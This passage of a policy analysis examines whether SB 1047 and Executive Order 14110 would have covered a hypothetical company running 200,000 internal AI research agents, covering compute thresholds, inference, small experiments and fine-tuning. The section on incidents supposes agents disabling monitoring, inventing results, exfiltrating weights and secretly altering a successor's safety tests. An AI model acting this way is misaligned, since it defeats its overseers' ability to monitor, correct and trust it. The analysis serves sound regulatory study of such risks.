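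The company might not have had to submit a second statement, because the yearly duty did not apply to a model kept out of commercial and public use. The state could have argued that using a model to develop the next product is commercial use, since the bill did not define the term. But the rest of the section distinguishes a developer's own use from commercial availability, so the company would probably have won that argument. The company might also have argued that it did not owe the 30-day statement, because the bill described that statement's contents in the subdivision on annual statements. That argument is weak, because section 22603(h) names the developer's own use as a trigger.

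Other duties would not have depended on how the company used the model. The yearly outside audit would have covered all of section 22603, including whether the company had assessed the model before setting its agents to work. The company would have had to publish a redacted version of the audit report. Employees with reasonable cause to think the company was breaking the rules could have gone to the Attorney General, and the company could not have lawfully retaliated. For a model that outsiders never see, auditors and employees might have been the most useful checks in the bill.

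Enforcement was weaker if nothing went wrong, because the penalties based on training cost required actual harm or an imminent threat. For the example company, whose base model cost about $210 million to train, these penalties could have reached about $21 million for a first violation and $63 million for a later one. If the company had skipped the assessment and no harm had followed, the Attorney General could still have asked a court to order it to comply. Calvin describes the standard for such orders under California law as high but reachable.

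### Faster research was not a critical harm

The assessment, the safeguards and the ban all concerned critical harm, and the bill's definition of that term does not mention faster AI research. Besides mass-casualty weapons and major cyberattacks, it covers mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. Research agents often work with limited oversight, but to meet this part of the definition they would also have to cause harm on that scale through such conduct.

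The last category covers "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. A sudden leap in one company's AI abilities might eventually lead to such a harm, but is hard to describe as one itself. The example company could therefore have assessed its model honestly, found no unreasonable risk, and let its agents double the pace of its research.

Using the model for research inside the company could have triggered a duty under SB 1047 indirectly. A critical harm counted if the model "materially enabled" it, and a model that helped build a dangerous successor might have done that. The drafters anticipated this, so section 22603(a)(3)(E) required the developer's test plan to address the risk that the model could help "create another covered model".

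The same provision covered the use of a model to make "post-training modifications", which the bill defined broadly to include fine-tuning a model, giving it new tools or data, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software. This partly makes up for the weakness in the exemption. Agents that only fine-tuned their own base model might not have triggered the precautions of section 22603(b), but the company's test procedure would still have had to address the modifications they could make to that model, regardless of any later use.

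The duty was to plan tests, however, and the company wrote its own plan. That plan might have included tests of whether the model could remove its own safeguards or run a large training job without help, or it might have covered the subject in only a paragraph. A court judging whether the company had taken reasonable care could have compared its protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models, so a company that ignored automated research while its competitors tested for it would have struggled to show reasonable care. The words "another covered model" also exclude a successor below the thresholds, even one as capable as the base model.

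### Incidents among the agents

The duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours applied to every developer of a covered model, even if no one outside the company could use it. These incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", the escape of a model's weights, and the critical failure of controls, such as those limiting who can modify the model.

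The phrase about autonomous behaviour is hard to apply to research agents. An employee who tells an agent to speed up a training run is presumably a user, although the bill did not define the word. If the agent switches off a monitoring program because it slows the run down, the employee did not request that. When one agent assigns work to another, it is unclear whether any user has made a request. Taken literally, the phrase could cover much of what 200,000 agents do on an ordinary day.

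The duty also applied only to an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". An agent wasting a week of computing time or inventing an experimental result would not normally meet that test. An agent copying the base model's weights to an outside server probably would, if the model could help someone build a weapon. An agent secretly altering a successor model's safety tests is a harder case, because the company would have to show how the false result made a critical harm more likely.

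According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June draft mentioned only the behaviour of a covered model. The final bill added covered model derivatives. A research agent probably counts as a derivative because it combines a model with other software.

The 72 hours began when the developer learned of the incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. People could not read the example company's ten million tokens a second, so the company would know only what its monitoring picked up. Poor monitoring would have meant fewer incidents to report, but it might also have been evidence that the company had failed to take reasonable care.

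### What the order could have revealed

Using a model triggered no duty under section 4.2(a) of the order. Setting 200,000 agents to work would not by itself have given the example company any new duty to the government. The order's opening policies called for testing AI systems "before they are put to use", but they guided federal agencies and placed no duty on companies.

The agents' work could still have fallen under the reporting duty because it contributes to the next model. Under the Federal Register text, companies had to report on current and future work "related to training, developing, or producing" dual-use foundation models. Developing a model includes more than training it, and "related to" makes the phrase broader still. If agents write the training code for a successor, choose its settings and prepare its data, they are helping to develop it on any ordinary reading of the word.

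The order also required companies to report how they protected the integrity of the training process against sophisticated threats. An intruder who gained control of agents that can change training code could use them to tamper with training, so a complete report would probably have had to mention these agents.

All this applied only if the successor was itself a reportable model. Agents could have worked on a general model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations without bringing that project under the duty, because the model would have fallen below the order's temporary threshold. The order's list of danger tests would not have filled this gap, because it did not include a model's ability to do AI research. Until official guidance on testing was ready, companies had to report any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.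 Self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines, is only distantly related to the ability to do AI research.

How much officials learned would also have depended on what they asked, because the order told the Secretary of Commerce to require the reports but left the details to the department. Under the proposed rule's open-ended power to ask questions, officials could have asked how many agents the company ran, what the agents had access to and how much of the next model was their work. Section 4.2(a) gave officials no power to act on the answers, so the company could lawfully have continued even after reporting that agents were writing nearly all the code for its next model.

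## Would the computing spent on running research agents have counted?

Running the agents would not have counted toward either compute threshold. The order and SB 1047 counted the operations used to train a model, and running agents is inference, which does not change a model's weights. The example company could have run its 200,000 agents for years without changing the count for any of its models. The only real doubt is about reinforcement learning, in which a model writes large amounts of text as part of its own training.

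### What "trained using" leaves out

The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) and SB 1047 both use the words "trained using" before the figure of 10^26 operations. Operations that a company performs with a model after training do not fit that phrase, however many there are.

The rest of SB 1047 supports this reading. AGORA's copy defines a model weight as a parameter "adjusted through training", and its definition of a full shutdown lists training a covered model separately from the model itself. The $100 million condition uses cloud prices "at the start of training", when a developer cannot know how heavily it will use the finished model.

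One clause of the order, in Section 4.2(c) on foreign customers of American cloud companies, is worded more loosely. It refers to a model that "requires" more than 10^26 operations, without specifying what the operations are for. A lawyer might argue that this includes a model that needs enormous amounts of inference to be useful. The argument would probably fail, because the clause also mentions the cluster on which the model "is trained", and the whole subsection concerns training runs.

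The Commerce Department's proposed rule, in the Federal Register (2024), probably would not have counted running an agent as training, although it defined training as any process by which a model "learns from data". The rule's examples of training are techniques from pre-training and fine-tuning, which adjust a model's weights. An agent that reads notes on yesterday's failed experiment will do better today, but its weights stay the same. If reading notes were training, every long conversation with a chatbot would be a training run, and the bureau could not have expected so few companies to pass its thresholds.

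In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares Executive Order 14110 with the EU's AI Act and Britain's emerging code of practice for frontier AI, and finds that none of the three imposes a duty tied to inference.

### When the agents would pass 10^26 operations

The example company's agents use 4 × 10^18 operations a second, which gives the time they need to pass the threshold:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days

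If the agents started work on 1 January, they would pass 10^26 operations on 17 October without any training runs. After nearly two and a half years, they would have used as many operations as the company used to train the base model. Reaching either total would have had no legal significance.

The omission matters little for this company because its base model is above the threshold anyway. It would matter much more if the base model had taken only 5 × 10^25 operations to train. Running the agents would then push the model over the threshold after about 145 days if the rule added inference to training compute, but would never do so under the actual wording.

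The wording also distinguishes between two ways of getting the same work done with the same amount of compute. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* describes a model that uses 10^26 operations for training and 10^26 for inference. Its owner can double the output by spending another 10^26 operations on running twice as many copies, or by using those operations to train a better model. Total compute is 3 × 10^26 either way. Only the second option takes the model above the threshold, which required more than 10^26 training operations.

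### How extra inference raises capability

A company can use extra inference to run more copies of a model, which do more work, or to get a better result on a single task from the same weights. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes two basic ways to get a better result. A model can reason for longer, working through intermediate steps and revising its answer, or it can make many separate attempts, from which a test or a vote for the most common answer selects one. Some systems combine the two by exploring several lines of reasoning and developing the most promising.

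Repeated attempts work well when the results are easy to check. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance per attempt of finding a way to speed up a piece of code, and its attempts are independent. With n attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 63% for 100 attempts and over 99% for 500. The company can measure which version runs fastest, so it doesn't need an expert to pick the best one. Repeated attempts are much less useful for deciding which research question to pursue, because no quick test identifies the right answer.

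Agents can also check one another's work. One writes the code, another looks for mistakes, and a third reruns the experiment. Each check requires more inference and helps only to the extent that the checker notices errors the first agent missed.

The game of Go shows clearly how large the effect can be. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero (2017) combined a neural network with a search that called the network thousands of times to explore possible moves. Without the search, the final network had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. With the search and the same weights, its rating was 5,185, far above any human player. However, most research lacks the fixed rules and clear winner that Go has.

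### How much training compute inference can replace

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute on each request can replace about 100 times the training compute. Beyond that, general performance tends to level off, but in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute.

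These estimates come largely from *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a 2023 Epoch AI analysis by Villalobos and David Atkinson, which found that the savings vary by technique and subject. Pistillo and Villalobos add charts based on two studies of repeated attempts. In one, making ten times as many attempts helped as much as training with five times the compute. In the other, using 1,000 times more inference compute helped as much as training with over 100 times the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure such savings.

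Their starting point also overstates the gains still available. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, they treat about 10^11 operations of inference as normal. That is roughly what such a model needs for one token, by the counting rule of 2 × N. A research agent that writes thousands of tokens on a task already uses far more than that, so it has presumably used up part of the possible gain.

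*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026) provides a newer measurement. The paper came out of a fellowship at MIRI, a research institute that had an interest in the result because its proposed treaty on superintelligence relies on training-compute thresholds. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and compared their benchmark scores at different numbers of inference tokens. On GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models trained with about 10^25 operations reached with 111,300.

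Ruiloba Portilla estimates that it takes about 25 times more inference to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. The two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, so the true figure on this test may be lower. Both figures fit the earlier estimates. Models with more training compute also scored higher at every level of inference, and scores levelled off in every half-year period examined. The number of tokens that models could use before their scores levelled off has generally grown.

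The results for coding are less favourable to small models. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, which tests programming for scientific problems, it gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools, the smaller model gained at least as much as the larger one. SciCode is closer to AI research than tau2-bench is, and on SciCode extra inference looks like a poor substitute for training.

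That seems to contradict Pistillo and Villalobos, who found that the trade goes furthest in coding. The two results probably measure different things, since the studies behind the older estimates let a model make a huge number of attempts, while the comparison of OpenAI's models varied only how long each model reasoned. A research agent's work includes both kinds of task. Repeated attempts suit tuning a program for measured speed, whereas working out why a training run failed depends more on the quality of the reasoning. The comparison also rests on two models at three settings each, and nobody seems to have measured the trade on whole research projects.

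Even so, these rates give an estimate of how much more inference the company's agents would need if they ran on a weaker model. Suppose again that the base model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. If each tenfold saving in training compute requires 25 times more inference, that model could match one trained with 10^26 operations by using about 2.6 times as many tokens on each task. To match the company's actual base model, trained with 3 × 10^26, it would need about 12 times as many. The chips that run 200,000 agents could then do the work of only about 16,000 agents. The company could stay below the threshold and keep much of its agents' ability, but it would get far less research done for the same money.

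### Ord's argument against training-compute thresholds

The philosopher Toby Ord drew a broad conclusion from this trade in February 2025. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that it "threatens to break this entire approach" of governing AI by training compute. The argument uses a rule of thumb in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

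By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times more inference performs almost like a model trained with 10^27, because four extra orders of magnitude of inference improve performance as much as 2.8 orders of magnitude of training. Only the second model would have been reportable under the order, since the first used a hundred times less training compute than the threshold.

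Ord expects the problem to appear first on a few important tasks, since a company could afford 100,000 times more inference on a handful of problems but not on everything its model does. A company with research agents is well placed to do this because it can move thousands of them from routine experiments to one important question.

The main limit is that gains from more inference level off. Ord accepts that a model of GPT-4's level might make little use of 100,000 times more inference, because many techniques reach a point where more computing no longer helps. But researchers were quickly raising the performance that techniques could reach before levelling off. OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. Ord also thought that OpenAI's o3-based deep research system might outperform a model pre-trained with 10^26 operations while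 being below the threshold itself.

Ord (2025) is more cautious in the October revision of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. He says that inference could "complicate" governance by compute thresholds and that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

Ruiloba Portilla's measurements match Ord's rate almost exactly. If it takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute to replace one order of magnitude of training compute, then each order of magnitude of inference replaces about 0.7 of training. Ord and Ruiloba Portilla disagree about how much training inference can replace. Ruiloba Portilla argues that the plateaus make a jump from 10^24 to 10^27 unlikely, and concludes that training thresholds are still useful.

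The plateaus would keep small models from matching a model at the threshold, but not models just below it. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, near the upper end for most leading models of 2025, needed the equivalent of less than twice its training compute to match a model at the threshold. That is well within the range where computing spent on running a model can substitute for training. Even if Ord's most dramatic example never happens, the order's threshold would still have separated models that performed alike.

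Ord considers adding inference compute to the threshold but sees a serious problem. A model's training compute is fixed once training ends, while its inference compute depends on how people use it. Thresholds exist to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", and a combined count would regulate both.

Ord tentatively suggests still counting only training compute but adding a second, lower threshold. The rules would cover every model with more than 10^26 operations of pre-training, and also any model above the lower threshold, such as 10^24, if its developer had trained it further to benefit from large amounts of inference. The second threshold would cover the company's agents, built on a base model of 5 × 10^25 operations, if fine-tuning had taught the model to reason for longer, regardless of how many agents the company ran.

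The number of developers involved would have been manageable at first, since Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with models above 10^24 operations at the end of 2024. But officials would have to decide when further training makes a model good at using inference, and nearly every developer now trains models to reason. Ord concedes that the fix is more complex and leaves fewer clear cutoffs. Pistillo and Villalobos would instead convert unusually heavy inference into its training equivalent and add that to the total, which requires officials to trust the conversion rate.

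### Text generated during reinforcement learning

Training and inference are harder to separate in reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate attempts at a task before it can learn from them. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, so a developer who wanted a low count could argue that only the computing used to adjust the model's weights is training.

The usual way of counting training compute undermines that argument. A third of the operations in the standard formula are the same as those in inference. If operations had to change the weights directly to count, the formula would be wrong for every model. The model also learns from the attempts. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing 4.9 million games against itself, and it would be strange to say those games were not part of its training.

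The proposed rule would have given a developer even less room to argue that the computing power used to produce the attempts doesn't count. It named reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences guide the adjustments, as an example of training. It also defined training as a "process", and a process normally includes its steps. The order's phrase "trained using" is less explicit, but on any ordinary understanding, computing power that produces the attempts is used to train the model. The developer's better argument would be that the order did not settle whether later stages of training count at all. Pistillo and Villalobos think the order is unclear on this point for fine-tuning generally.

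Counting the computing spent on running research agents can greatly increase the total training compute. Generating a token takes a third as many operations as learning from it. In the training run shown in the table, the learning step alone takes 6 × 10^25 operations.

| Share of generated text that the model learns from | Operations to generate it | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | No |
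| Half | 4 × 10^25 | 10^26 | No, exactly at the line |
| One-tenth | 2 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^26 | Yes |

Developers often discard attempts that teach the model little, so the last row is plausible. If each task takes an agent hours, generating the attempts could easily use the largest share of the computing.

There is little public evidence on how much compute reinforcement learning uses. Ord's October report, relying on an industry newsletter, says that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training on Grok 4, and puts the reinforcement learning at about 10^26 operations. On those figures, Grok 4 would be close to the threshold without reinforcement learning and clearly above it with reinforcement learning included. Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10^26 operations for the whole model implies about 2.5 × 10^26 for each half, which would put Grok 4 above the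 threshold even without reinforcement learning. Grok 4 is a 2025 model, and reinforcement learning may well take a larger share of compute in the leading models of late 2026, but there is no firm public figure to confirm this.

Researchers also disagree about how long companies will keep expanding reinforcement learning. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, uses OpenAI's published charts to estimate that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference. If that is right, companies will soon get better value from inference, which neither measure counted. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* finds the pattern interesting but the evidence weak, because the charts contain few data points and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis.

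The difficult case is work that serves as both research and training. The example company's agents record their experiments, and the company uses some of those records for fine-tuning. The computing operations that produced the records were probably not training compute, because the agents did the work for its results. Similarly, nobody counts the effort of writing a book as training compute when a model later trains on it. Using the records to train a different model raises a separate question about successor models.

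The answer could change if the company chose the agents' tasks because they made good training exercises, or updated the weights every night from the day's work. Running the agents and training them would then be a single process, which fits the proposed rule's definition well. A year of it would take about 1.3 × 10^26 operations for generation alone, enough to pass the threshold if the whole year counted as one training run. An official could not tell this arrangement from ordinary research by looking at the chips, because the agents would be doing the same things. The two would differ in the company's plans and in what it did with the records.

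### Objections to counting inference

Lawmakers had good reasons to leave inference out. Suppose a chat service uses a model the same size as the example company's and answers a billion questions a day, at 1,000 tokens each. It would use 4 × 10^23 operations a day and pass 10^26 after 250 days, sooner than the research agents would, even though most of its answers might concern recipes and homework. A simple count of inference would therefore have covered popular services as well as automated research.

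This much inference is not unusual for a large company. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite Google, which attributed 60% of its machine-learning energy use between 2019 and 2021 to inference, and Meta, which reported 65% for a language model in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running agents later rose 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity rose 2.6-fold.

A running total is also a poor measure of what a model can do. The chat model is no more dangerous on day 251 than on day 249. Extra inference raises capability when a company concentrates it on one task, but not when it is spread over a billion short answers. A weak model with enough users would eventually pass any fixed figure, and a strong model might never come near it, even if a small team used it to design a weapon.

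A developer would also learn the total too late. It can estimate training compute in advance, but it cannot predict how many people will use the model over several years. If the duties began only when inference compute crossed the threshold, the developer might have to prepare a safety plan for a model that had been in use for most of a year.

Tracking inference also raises problems of attribution and privacy. Ansari points out that a large training job usually belongs to one identifiable customer, whereas inference consists of many small requests, many of them from other programs. Finding out what the requests are for requires looking at them, which intrudes on users much more than recording the size of a training run does.

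These objections carry less weight for agents inside one company. The example company knows how many agents it runs, owns the records of their work and has no outside users whose privacy is at stake. It could easily report its 1.3 × 10^26 operations a year of internal inference. Officials could use that number to estimate how much research the agents were doing, which they cannot do from training compute, though they would learn little about how capable each agent was. They would also need a rule for sorting the work by purpose, because the same agents could work on a successor's training code and on payroll software in a single day.

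## Would many small training runs have been added together?

No, they would not have been added together. Research agents' experiments are training, so their operations would have counted, but only towards the small model each experiment produced. The order and SB 1047 set their thresholds for a single model, and the Commerce Department's proposed rule set its threshold for a single training run. None of the three set a threshold for a company's total training. It is harder to say how they would have treated one model that a company trains in stages or updates continually.

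### The unit of counting

All three texts use the singular: the order refers to "any model" and the proposed rule to "any AI model training run" (both in the Federal Register), and SB 1047 refers to "an artificial intelligence model" (in AGORA's copy). Reading the singular as including the plural would only bring in several large models, not combine many small models into one large one.

The example company's experiments come to:

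1,000 × (2 × 10^23) = 2 × 10^26 operations a year

That total is twice the threshold, but each experiment uses only 1/500 of it. At Heim and Koessler's price, one experiment costs about $140,000 and a year of them about $140 million. The experiments would have met both of SB 1047's conditions for a covered model if they were added together. If each was counted separately, the company could have run ten times as many without any of them coming close to either condition.

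The order's wording weighs against counting experiments toward the training compute of the large model they helped design. Section 4.2(a) lists "training, developing, or producing" a model as separate activities, and an experiment on a different model fits better under developing. An official might still have argued that the large model was "trained using" the experiments because they supplied its design. If the company started its large run from the weights of an experimental model, the operations that shaped those weights would count, because they would be part of the large model's training.

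The order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Each of these experiments is twice that size, so if the agents had been working on biological models, all 1,000 would have exceeded the threshold without being added together. The Bureau of Industry and Security planned to cover such models in a separate survey.

It was sensible not to add runs together, because a thousand models of ten billion parameters each are together not much better at designing a weapon than one of them is. A company-wide count suits a different purpose, such as slowing AI research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes to do this by having companies log all their computing in chip-hours and disclose what it was for.

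### Why research consists of small runs

Full-size runs cost too much to repeat. The example company could run 1,500 experiments for the cost of one base model. Researchers therefore fit a curve to their small-run results and extend it to the size of the planned run. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the compute at every size they test, they expect a similar saving in the large run.

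Agents give a company reason to run more of these experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, treats progress in AI software as a product of research labour, which supplies the ideas and the code, and the computing that tests them. One version of this model, which Tadepalli takes from Ryan Greenblatt, is:

Software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

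If agents increase a company's research labour tenfold but the company runs no more experiments than before, progress speeds up by a factor of about 3.5. If the company also increases its research compute tenfold, progress speeds up by a factor of ten. These figures depend on assumed exponents. Tadepalli's main conclusion is that AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration at Anthropic, well below METR's 80%, once the estimate allows for the extra research compute that faster researchers make worth buying. Tadepalli says this conclusion does not depend on the exponents.

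### How companies divide their research computing

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the final training runs of released models use less than half of research computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public.

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
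|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The OpenAI total comes from press reports of documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes projections for the last months of the year. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the $1 billion. It combined training and research because it could not tell how OpenAI separated them. If OpenAI had spread the research cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share for final runs about 8%, so the two-year assumption changes little.

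The cost of the final runs is less certain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which gives a range of about $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even the highest figure is less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute. For most of the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations and converted it to dollars.

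The remaining 90% paid for experiments, but also for generating synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Spending is also an imperfect guide to operations, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. If the rest of the work got only a third as many operations per dollar as final runs, final runs would account for about 24% of the operations, still leaving three-quarters outside them. The example company's experiments are modest by comparison, since a year of them takes less compute than its base model did.

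More recent figures separate research from serving customers but do not separate experiments from final runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's 2025 computing was split about evenly between research and development and inference. For Anthropic, Epoch AI uses press reports that the company spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Anthropic has since proposed compute allocation as a standard public measure, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

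The compute used for final training runs can fall even as the total used for development rises. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks its total development compute, including experiments, was probably higher. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

### Whether small findings hold at large scale

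There is little public evidence on how much agents learn from small training runs. AlphaEvolve's speed-up of Gemini's training carried over to full-size runs, but it came from a faster calculation, which engineers can check directly and which does not change how a model learns. METR's assessment of Anthropic adds little that outsiders can use because parts of it are redacted. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". If that description is accurate, some of Anthropic's findings would be useful well beyond the models they came from, though they may not have come from small experiments.

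Researchers can extrapolate loss more reliably than any other result. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The example company's base model used 1,500 times as much compute as one of its experiments, a much smaller gap. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, also describes loss as a way to forecast a model's strength after pre-training.

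Predicting the loss of a familiar method is easier than predicting whether a new method will keep its advantage at larger scale. Suppose a change saves half the compute at 10^21 operations, a third at 10^22 and a sixth at 10^23. If the trend continues, the saving will be gone at 10^24, well below the size of the final training run. Other gains grow with scale. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, outperforms older recurrent designs by more as models get larger, so a small test would understate its advantage. Testing at several sizes reveals both patterns, but not problems that begin only above the largest size tested.

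Loss also does not reflect much of what later training adds. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), a report on Kaplan's figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Test settings differed, so small gaps in these scores mean little. But agents that judged every idea by loss in a small pre-training run would probably overlook improvements in reinforcement learning.

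Judging by the spending figures, companies do not seem to fully trust small tests either. Denain and Wu say leading companies spend heavily on experiments because they need to find out "which ideas work at scale". Companies that follow them can save money by copying what worked. This may partly explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. Epoch AI uses that case to show how far efficiency can make up for a small budget.

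Whether findings from small runs hold at larger sizes makes little difference to whether the company's research would reach the thresholds. If they hold, the company can do nearly all its research in runs far below 10^26 operations. If they don't, it has to test at larger sizes, but it has plenty of room to do so without exceeding the thresholds. Even a trial run with a third of the base model's compute would not have to be reported as a run of its own, because it would use exactly 10^26 operations and both measures required more than that.

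### One model trained in stages

Counting by model and counting by run give different totals when a company trains the same model more than once. In the table, each stage, branch or nightly update is a separate run.

| Training | Largest run | Largest model | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate experiments of 2 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^26 |
| One model trained in two stages of 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
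| Three copies of an 8 × 10^25 model, each trained with 3 × 10^25 more | 8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| A 5 × 10^25 model updated every night for a year with 3 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 |

Under the order, the better reading is that every operation that shaped a model's weights counts towards that model. Training changes the weights at every step, so if changed weights made a new model, no model would ever reach the threshold. This is a reason to reject the argument, which a company could make, that the second stage created a new model. Under this reading, the shared first stage counts three times in the case of the three copies. Denain and Wu avoid such double-counting when they add up a company's spending, but it is not a problem when the threshold applies to each model separately.

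SB 1047 points the same way. It defines fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a covered model or its derivative, and a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is not yet covered. The second stage is therefore not fine-tuning in the bill's sense, and most naturally belongs to the model's initial training. At Heim and Koessler's price the two stages cost about $112 million, enough to meet the bill's cost condition. (Further training of a model that is already covered falls under separate rules.)

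However, the bill required companies to meet its first duties before initial training began. A company that decided on the second stage only after seeing the results of the first could not have done so in time. A court might have accepted compliance before the second stage, but the bill's text does not provide for this.

The proposed rule is the least clear of the three. Its broad definition of a training run could cover one stage of training or the whole sequence. The bureau would have had a good argument for adding up the stages' compute if the company had planned them together, and a weaker one if it had decided on them months apart. The question would have come up often, because developers now routinely follow pre-training with reinforcement learning, which Kaplan calls the second stage of training.

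The model updated every night would pass 10^26 operations on the 167th night if the updates were counted together, but would never pass it if each update counted as a separate run. Updates made without a break and for the same purpose look more like one continuing process. The bureau could have added a sentence to the final rule saying whether to count them together.

### What a report on the large run would have revealed

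Defenders of the thresholds can reply that an experiment matters only once its result is used in a large run, which the company would have had to report. The proposed rule would indeed have required the example company to notify the government if it planned a successor above 10^26 operations.

But none of the bureau's required topics specifically concerns how the company found its methods. In routine answers, the company could have described a well-guarded training run without mentioning that agents had designed it or that it used the best of 1,000 experiments. It would also have left out failed ideas and methods it was saving for later. Officials had the power to ask about all this, but they would have had to think of the questions themselves.

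Even full answers might not have shown how much the agents had contributed. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers on both sides remained very uncertain. Officials would have had an advantage over METR's readers because the rule treated companies' answers as confidential, which would have given a company less reason to hide its methods from the government than from its competitors.

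The reply fails altogether when the large run is itself below the threshold. Radar Digital reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records. That is less than one would expect from the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, and Anthropic is the company with the best-documented automated research. Some Claude models may still have exceeded the threshold, and one would have been enough to require Anthropic to report. But officials would have learned about the experiments behind the other models only if they had used that report to ask about them.

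## Would fine-tuned versions have been covered?

The executive order would have covered every fine-tuned version of the example company's base model, because each version keeps the 3 × 10^26 operations of its original training. SB 1047 had separate rules for fine-tuned versions. Read literally, those rules leave out fine-tuning that costs $10 million or less, which may include each of the company's five rounds. The bill would probably have covered the versions anyway once they ran as research agents, because it also applied to copies of a covered model combined with other software.

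### How SB 1047 sorted modified models

SB 1047's final text defines fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a covered model or derivative "by exposing it to additional data". The definition covers reinforcement learning, because scored attempts at a task are data even when the model generated them. It doesn't cover training a new model on the old one's outputs, because the new model starts with its own weights.

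Whether a fine-tuned version became a new covered model, a derivative or neither depended on two numbers.

| Operations used to fine-tune a covered model | Cost above $10 million | Cost of $10 million or less |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 × 10^25 | Derivative | Not mentioned |
| Exactly 3 × 10^25 | Fits both definitions | Not mentioned |
| More than 3 × 10^25 | New covered model | Not mentioned |

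The derivative clause is easy to misread. Covington's *California Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2024), a law firm's summary, reverses it, describing derivatives as models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

Copies could also count as derivatives without any fine-tuning. The bill included unmodified copies, copies modified after training in ways other than fine-tuning, and any copy "combined with other software". Research agents fit the last description, so all 200,000 of the example company's agents would have been derivatives before the first round of fine-tuning.

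### The gap below $10 million

Whether a round of 10^25 operations falls into the gap depends on the price of computing. At Heim and Koessler's price, a round costs about $7 million. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of 10^26 operations at around $100 million, so a round would cost about $10 million, right at the threshold.

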